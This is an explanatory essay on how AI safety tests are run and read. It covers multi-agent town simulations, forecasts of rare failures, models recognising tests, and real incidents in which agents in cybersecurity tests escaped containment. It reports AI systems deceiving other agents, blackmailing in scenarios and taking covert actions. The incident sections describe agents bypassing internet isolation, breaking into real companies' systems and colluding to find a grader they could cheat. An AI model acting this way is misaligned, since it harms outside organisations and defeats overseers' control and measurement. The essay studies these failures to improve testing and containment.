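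The tests so far put one model in one situation for a few hours or days. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studies many agents living together for longer. Its simulated town has more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, and the agents remember events and their relationships. They have to obtain energy to survive, and can propose rules and vote on them. The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the agents have access to tools for committing them.

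Akkil and colleagues ran five towns, each with ten agents, for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the deceptions are those that Akkil and colleagues confirmed against the town's records.

| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
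|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

In its headline, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) calls Claude the safest and says that Grok "committed 180 crimes and went extinct within 4 days". The table is a poor basis for such a ranking. Claude's town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, mostly by agents who claimed to have no credits left so that others would give them some. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes but failed to keep themselves alive. Gemini's agents committed nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but both towns averaged about 46 crimes a day because Grok's lasted only four days.

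Akkil and colleagues do not claim to rank the models. They ran each set-up several times but present results from one representative run per town. They report that the general outcome was consistent across runs, though the numbers varied.

Consistency over a few runs is weaker evidence than it sounds. If n runs all end in the same way, the lowest probability of that outcome that is still compatible with them, at 95% confidence, is

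0.05^(1/n)

If every run of a simulated town ends the same way, the 95% lower confidence bound on the probability of that outcome is 37% for three runs, 55% for five and 74% for ten. It takes 59 runs with the same outcome to show, with 95% confidence, that it occurs at least 95% of the time. Counting the agents' thousands of actions instead of the towns doesn't make up for having few runs, because the actions affect one another. One theft can lead to a fight, then to revenge and eventually to widespread crime.

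The company's post claims that peaceful agents can learn bad habits from their neighbours. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but the paper reports three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town, all by one of the two Claude agents there. This shows that a Claude agent can commit crimes in a mixed town, but one case is not enough to show that its neighbours caused it to.

The deception counts could be read as evidence of the opposite, that living with other models made Claude more honest, though this evidence is about as weak. The ten agents in Claude's town averaged 1.8 confirmed deceptions each, so two agents behaving the same way would have produced three or four in the mixed town, but the two Claude agents there produced none. To test either idea, researchers would need to put two Claude agents among eight others, vary how those eight behave, and repeat each version many times.

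The study is more informative about scoring, because it checked the automatic judge against the town's records. In the mixed town, the judge flagged 28 deceptions. The records confirmed 12, seven were false alarms, and nine were claims nobody could check. In some of the false alarms, agents had truthfully reported thefts and fires that the judge marked as invented. The paper counts 237 crimes in the mixed town, while the company counts 352, so even a count of crimes depends on what one includes.

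### From "this can happen" to a rate

One run is enough to show that a model can do something, provided that someone has read the transcript and ruled out a scoring error. Saying how often it will happen takes much more. For a failure that needs a particular kind of situation, the rate in real use is

rate = how often the situation arises × how often the model fails in it

An invented scenario measures how often a model misbehaves in a situation, but not how often the situation arises. Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate could correspond to one case in a thousand tasks or one in a billion, depending on how often an agent faces replacement and has blackmail material in its inbox. Replayed conversations measure both factors together, but only for failures common enough to appear in the sample.

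In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in a test. In an ordinary test, researchers ask the model each question once and record whether it failed. But a model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply three times if asked 10,000 times. Its *elicitation probability* for that request would be 0.0003. Measuring these probabilities shows which requests came close to causing a failure, even if every recorded reply was safe.

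A larger set of requests will usually include some with higher elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, to argue that for large n this level often follows

−ln Q(n) = C / nᵏ

where C and k are constants that researchers estimate from the test. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The rest of the table follows from the formula:

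| One request in | Elicitation probability, at least | −ln Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 6.91 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.61 |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 3.07 |
| 100,000 | 12.9% | 2.05 |

Each number in the last column is two-thirds of the one above. If the testers had sent each of the 1,000 requests once, they would probably have seen no failures. Among 100,000 requests, at least one failure is almost certain, and the request most likely to fail would probably do so more than one time in ten.

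Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated up to 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with the results for the remaining requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

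A forecast that is only accurate to within a factor of ten can still distinguish a failure that will appear in the first week from one that may never appear. The forecasts that missed by more than that are a bigger concern. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, yet the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. One reason may be that the method uses only the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a few unusual requests can change the forecast a great deal.

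The method also worked to some extent for misaligned actions. Jones and colleagues gave a model up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. When none of the instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, the method's forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for a simpler method. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an answer about avoiding shutdown is not the same as trying to avoid it.

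The forecasts assume that requests in real use will be of the same kind as those in the test, only more numerous. This assumption will often be wrong, because attackers change their requests when the first ones fail and users find new jobs for a new model. The method could be used to estimate how bad the worst of 100,000 Bloom scenarios would be, but it could not turn Bloom's rate into a rate for real users, because their requests don't come from Bloom.

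Measuring elicitation probabilities also takes a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model. To count every harmful answer, they had to sample at least 100 replies to each request, which is still far too few to measure a failure that happens once in a million replies.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate rare failures from fewer replies. The researchers steer the model to produce harmful replies more often, then weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. Suppose the steered model gives 100 harmful replies in 1,000, with an average weight of 0.00001. The estimated rate for the original model is then 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one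 in a million. At that rate, an ordinary sample of a million replies would contain no harmful ones 37% of the time.

The estimate will usually be too low if the original model fails in ways that the steered model rarely does. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another method for estimating small elicitation probabilities and suggests using the resulting estimates as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

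## When an AI test is noticed, unrealistic or not contained

A chemist heating a sample in a flask can usually assume that testing won't change how the sample behaves, that the laboratory air acts on it as air does elsewhere, and that the reaction will stay in the flask. All three assumptions can fail when testers place an AI model in simulated surroundings. The results may still be informative, but often less so than the testers intended.

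### Recognising a test

Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

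*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 newer models with 746 transcripts. It asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether somebody was likely to use the output or to grade it, and took the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models in the study, so models are probably getting better at recognising tests.

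The study also found that every judge, whichever company had made it, rated real conversations with replies by Claude as more realistic than those with replies by GPT or Gemini. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in the scores, and still explained 8% to 11% when the judge rewrote up to nine of the last messages. When a candidate continues another model's conversations in a replay, they may therefore seem more or less like tests to it than its own would. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.2 could not have shown this. The effect may be small between two GPT models, since the main gap was between Claude and the rest.

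These scores measure ability, which a model may not always use. Asking whether a transcript comes from a test prompts the model to consider a possibility it might otherwise never have considered. A score could also be too low if the model hides its ability. Li and colleagues say nobody has yet tested for this.

### Recognising it without saying so

Testers often judge whether a model is aware of being tested by what it writes. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave four models research tasks in a simulated AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Li and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own tests of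 Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training, so the rate depends heavily on the scenarios and on when testers measure it.

How often a model appears to notice a test also depends on how researchers count. Souly and colleagues used a modified version of Petri, whose auditor can rewind a conversation and try again if the model refuses or says it is in a test. Suppose a model mentions a test in the first two attempts but not in the third. Counting only the last attempt gives a rate of 0%, counting any attempt gives 100%, and averaging over the attempts gives 67%. The study measured all three.

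If a model rarely mentions being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for awareness inside six open models. They compared each model's internal activity when told it was talking to a real user with its activity when told it was talking to an AI evaluator, then used the difference as a signal to look for in other prompts. In every model, the signal separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the layer where it worked best. Yet in at least 93.9% of each model's replies to questions from an honesty test, a judge found no sign that the model thought it was being tested. The signal also hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with a correlation never above 0.19.

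Real chats and benchmark questions also differ in subject and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences. But when the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards the "evaluator" side, the model wrote more about being in a test, which suggests that the signal is related to awareness of being tested.

### Changing what the model believes

Testers care whether a model notices a test mainly because noticing may change what it does. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often in runs that it labelled as real. But because the model chose those labels itself, researchers have to change its belief to find out whether that belief causes the behaviour.

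In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied whether models behave differently when they notice a test. They had trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. The training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but the models' written reasoning often showed that they were aware of being tested. The researchers altered what the reasoning said about this and let the models continue. The models took covert actions less often when the altered reasoning described the situation as a test, and more often when it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested accounted for part of the improvement.

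Tim Hua and colleagues tested their method on a model whose behavior in real use they already knew, in *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* (2025). They had trained the model to add type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a piece of code expects, during tests but not in real use. When they suppressed the model's internal signal for being in a test, it wrote code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clue that it was in a test. Like parameter recovery, this shows that the method can find a difference that researchers have planted. It may not find one that arose on its own and works differently.

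Li and colleagues report that Anthropic has made similar changes to the internal activity of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and that the changes also shifted safety-relevant behaviour.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it suspects a test. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 5% of real tasks. (These numbers are invented.) The two rates of misbehaviour are

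in the test: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

in real use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6%

The test would make the model look more than three times as safe as it is. The testers can't correct this by counting only the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, because those runs may differ in other ways, and the model may suspect a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

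Readers of a test report should check how often the model mentioned a test, whether that count includes conversations the auditor rewound, and whether the testers tried to change the model's belief that it was being tested. If they didn't try, a clean result shows only that the model behaves well when it may suspect a test. A bad result still shows that the model can behave badly, but the measured rate could be too low or too high. It could be too high because a model that thinks nothing is at stake may be less careful than it would be with real people.

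### Surroundings that respond wrongly

A language model that simulates an agent's tools can easily contradict itself if it loses track of what has already happened. For example, the agent might delete a file, list the folder and find the file still there. The agent might then delete the file again, look for a fault, or decide that the computer is fake. In each case, the testers are now measuring how the agent responds to a broken computer.

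Souly and colleagues found that, without enough guidance, the original Petri could invent suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results, or play an unrealistic user. The auditor could also change the behaviour it was supposed to measure. Because it was instructed to look for misalignment, it sometimes made harmless tasks sound worrying. In one case, it turned a request to improve a model's mathematics into a request to train the model to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, and the models being tested sometimes refused. Anyone who counted these refusals would have blamed the tested models for something the auditor had added. For a set of ordinary research tasks, Souly and colleagues removed the instruction to look for misalignment.

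Missing history can also reveal a test. A real coding session contains hours of earlier work, with half-finished files and old mistakes, but an invented one often starts from nothing. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes avoiding this by having the auditor take over a real session partway through and continue it. A judge compared the results with 30 other real transcripts and found the continuations about as realistic as the sessions they came from. Scenarios the auditor built from scratch did worse, and the judge preferred them to the real transcripts only 29% of the time. Continuing a real session still leaves some clues. One model under test remarked that an identifier the auditor had made up looked like a "fake mocked value".

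Researchers can measure realism by asking a judge to pick out the real version of a task, as OpenAI did with its simulated tools, but the choice alone doesn't show how the judge recognized the simulation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) also has a judge score each tool result from 0 (certainly simulated) to 1 (certainly real), which helps locate the fault. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares simulated results with real output from the same commands, checking, among other things, whether results fit with earlier actions and whether numbers such as file sizes are plausible.

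The AISI team used comparisons to separate models' suspicion about their surroundings from suspicion about the task. They built a simulation of the tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran tasks in it taken from their own staff's use of Claude Code. When models had to pick which of two transcripts came from a test, the best was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. But every model they tried could pick out the sabotage scenarios, which used the same simulated tools, so the tasks themselves must have revealed that many of these scenarios were tests.

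Better tools can't solve that problem. Souly and colleagues point out that the problem may not matter when the model will meet the same tasks in real use, because it would be just as suspicious there. This argument is good for common tasks but weaker for the rare and dangerous situations that testers most want to know about, since nobody knows how suspicious a model will be of a real one.

### When realism is unnecessary

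If testers only want to know whether a model can break into a well-defended network, and the model succeeds, it hardly matters that the company is invented or that the model knows this, as long as the defences are realistic. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back deliberately or run into a fault in the simulation.

A crude simulation can also be good enough for comparing two conditions, since errors that affect both equally cancel out. But an unconvincing mail server would spoil the comparison if it made the model dismiss a threat that appears in only one condition.

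Realism matters most when testers want to say how often something will happen. A reader should then look for a comparison between simulated and real sessions on the same tasks, and check some transcripts for contradictory tool results or remarks by the model about them. Without that comparison, the measured rate applies only to the simulation, though the transcripts can still show that the behaviour is possible.

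### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests for cases where a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the access.

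The models were trying to retrieve a hidden piece of information from an invented target. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company that helped run the tests, the internet was available. The models therefore began by taking real systems for simulated ones. They reacted differently when they saw evidence that the systems were real:

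- In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it had reached a real company. It carried on each time, and in two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it thought a date in 2026 had to be staged. Its harmful software ran on 15 real systems.
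- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond more appropriately, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The three models faced different situations, and two appear in only one run each, so the evidence for a trend is very weak. Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how the models got internet access, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company.

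Here, the models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation removed a reason for caution. Testers usually worry about the opposite effect, that such a belief will make models behave better than they would in real use.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in a cybersecurity test bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet. They communicated through channels they had no permission to use, and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed its part in July and published its full findings in August.

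These models mostly did not mistake the attack for part of the exercise. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, found that agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. The investigators saw no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. But this finding is based on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, and AI systems did much of the reading. Even if none of 30 randomly chosen agents made that mistake, up to about 10% of all the agents could have done so, at 95% confidence.

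The agents knew they were in a test, and this made matters worse. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but believed the scoring program would check how they got them. Most of the agents that joined the attack were looking for information about that program. OpenAI had not included the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

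### What the failures do to the results

A test that isn't contained can harm outsiders and spoil the measurement. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, meant to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Like the agents in a simulated town, they don't count as separate runs, and their scores don't measure what one agent could do alone.

The incidents are still strong evidence of what the models can do, because they succeeded against real systems. But it is hard to estimate from them how often released models would do the same, because the models in both companies' tests ran without some of the usual safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software could make attempts to compromise its infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. Leaving these out made the original test less accurate as a simulation, as well as less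 safe.

A table of scores may not show a leak. Readers can check whether the testers confirmed that the environment was closed before the test, monitored it during the test, and reviewed network records and transcripts afterwards. A report that mentions no incident is reassuring only if somebody looked for one. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the attack, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how serious the problem was.

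### Securing the test environment

In November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency responsible for cyber security, published *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance is for organisations that test AI models' cyber abilities, especially when the models can run code or use networks, or when the testers have turned off safeguards. It recommends that they:

- work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access
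- give it as few permissions as possible, with passwords and keys that expire quickly and that staff can cancel
- monitor the test, with people overseeing it
- rehearse an emergency shutdown and plan how to respond to an incident
- fix weaknesses and use what they learn in later tests

The agency also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions said there was no internet access, but the connection was open, and the false instruction led the models to misinterpret what they found. Anthropic thinks the models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems they could attack. A clear boundary is useful, but the OpenAI agents crossed one they had recognised, so testers also need a physical or technical barrier.

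Someone must also have the authority to stop a test quickly. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

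Tighter isolation can make a test less realistic, because many real jobs involve using the internet. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of live internet access against its risks. Testers could instead give the model copies of real websites, which would protect the originals, but a model that noticed the copies might behave differently.
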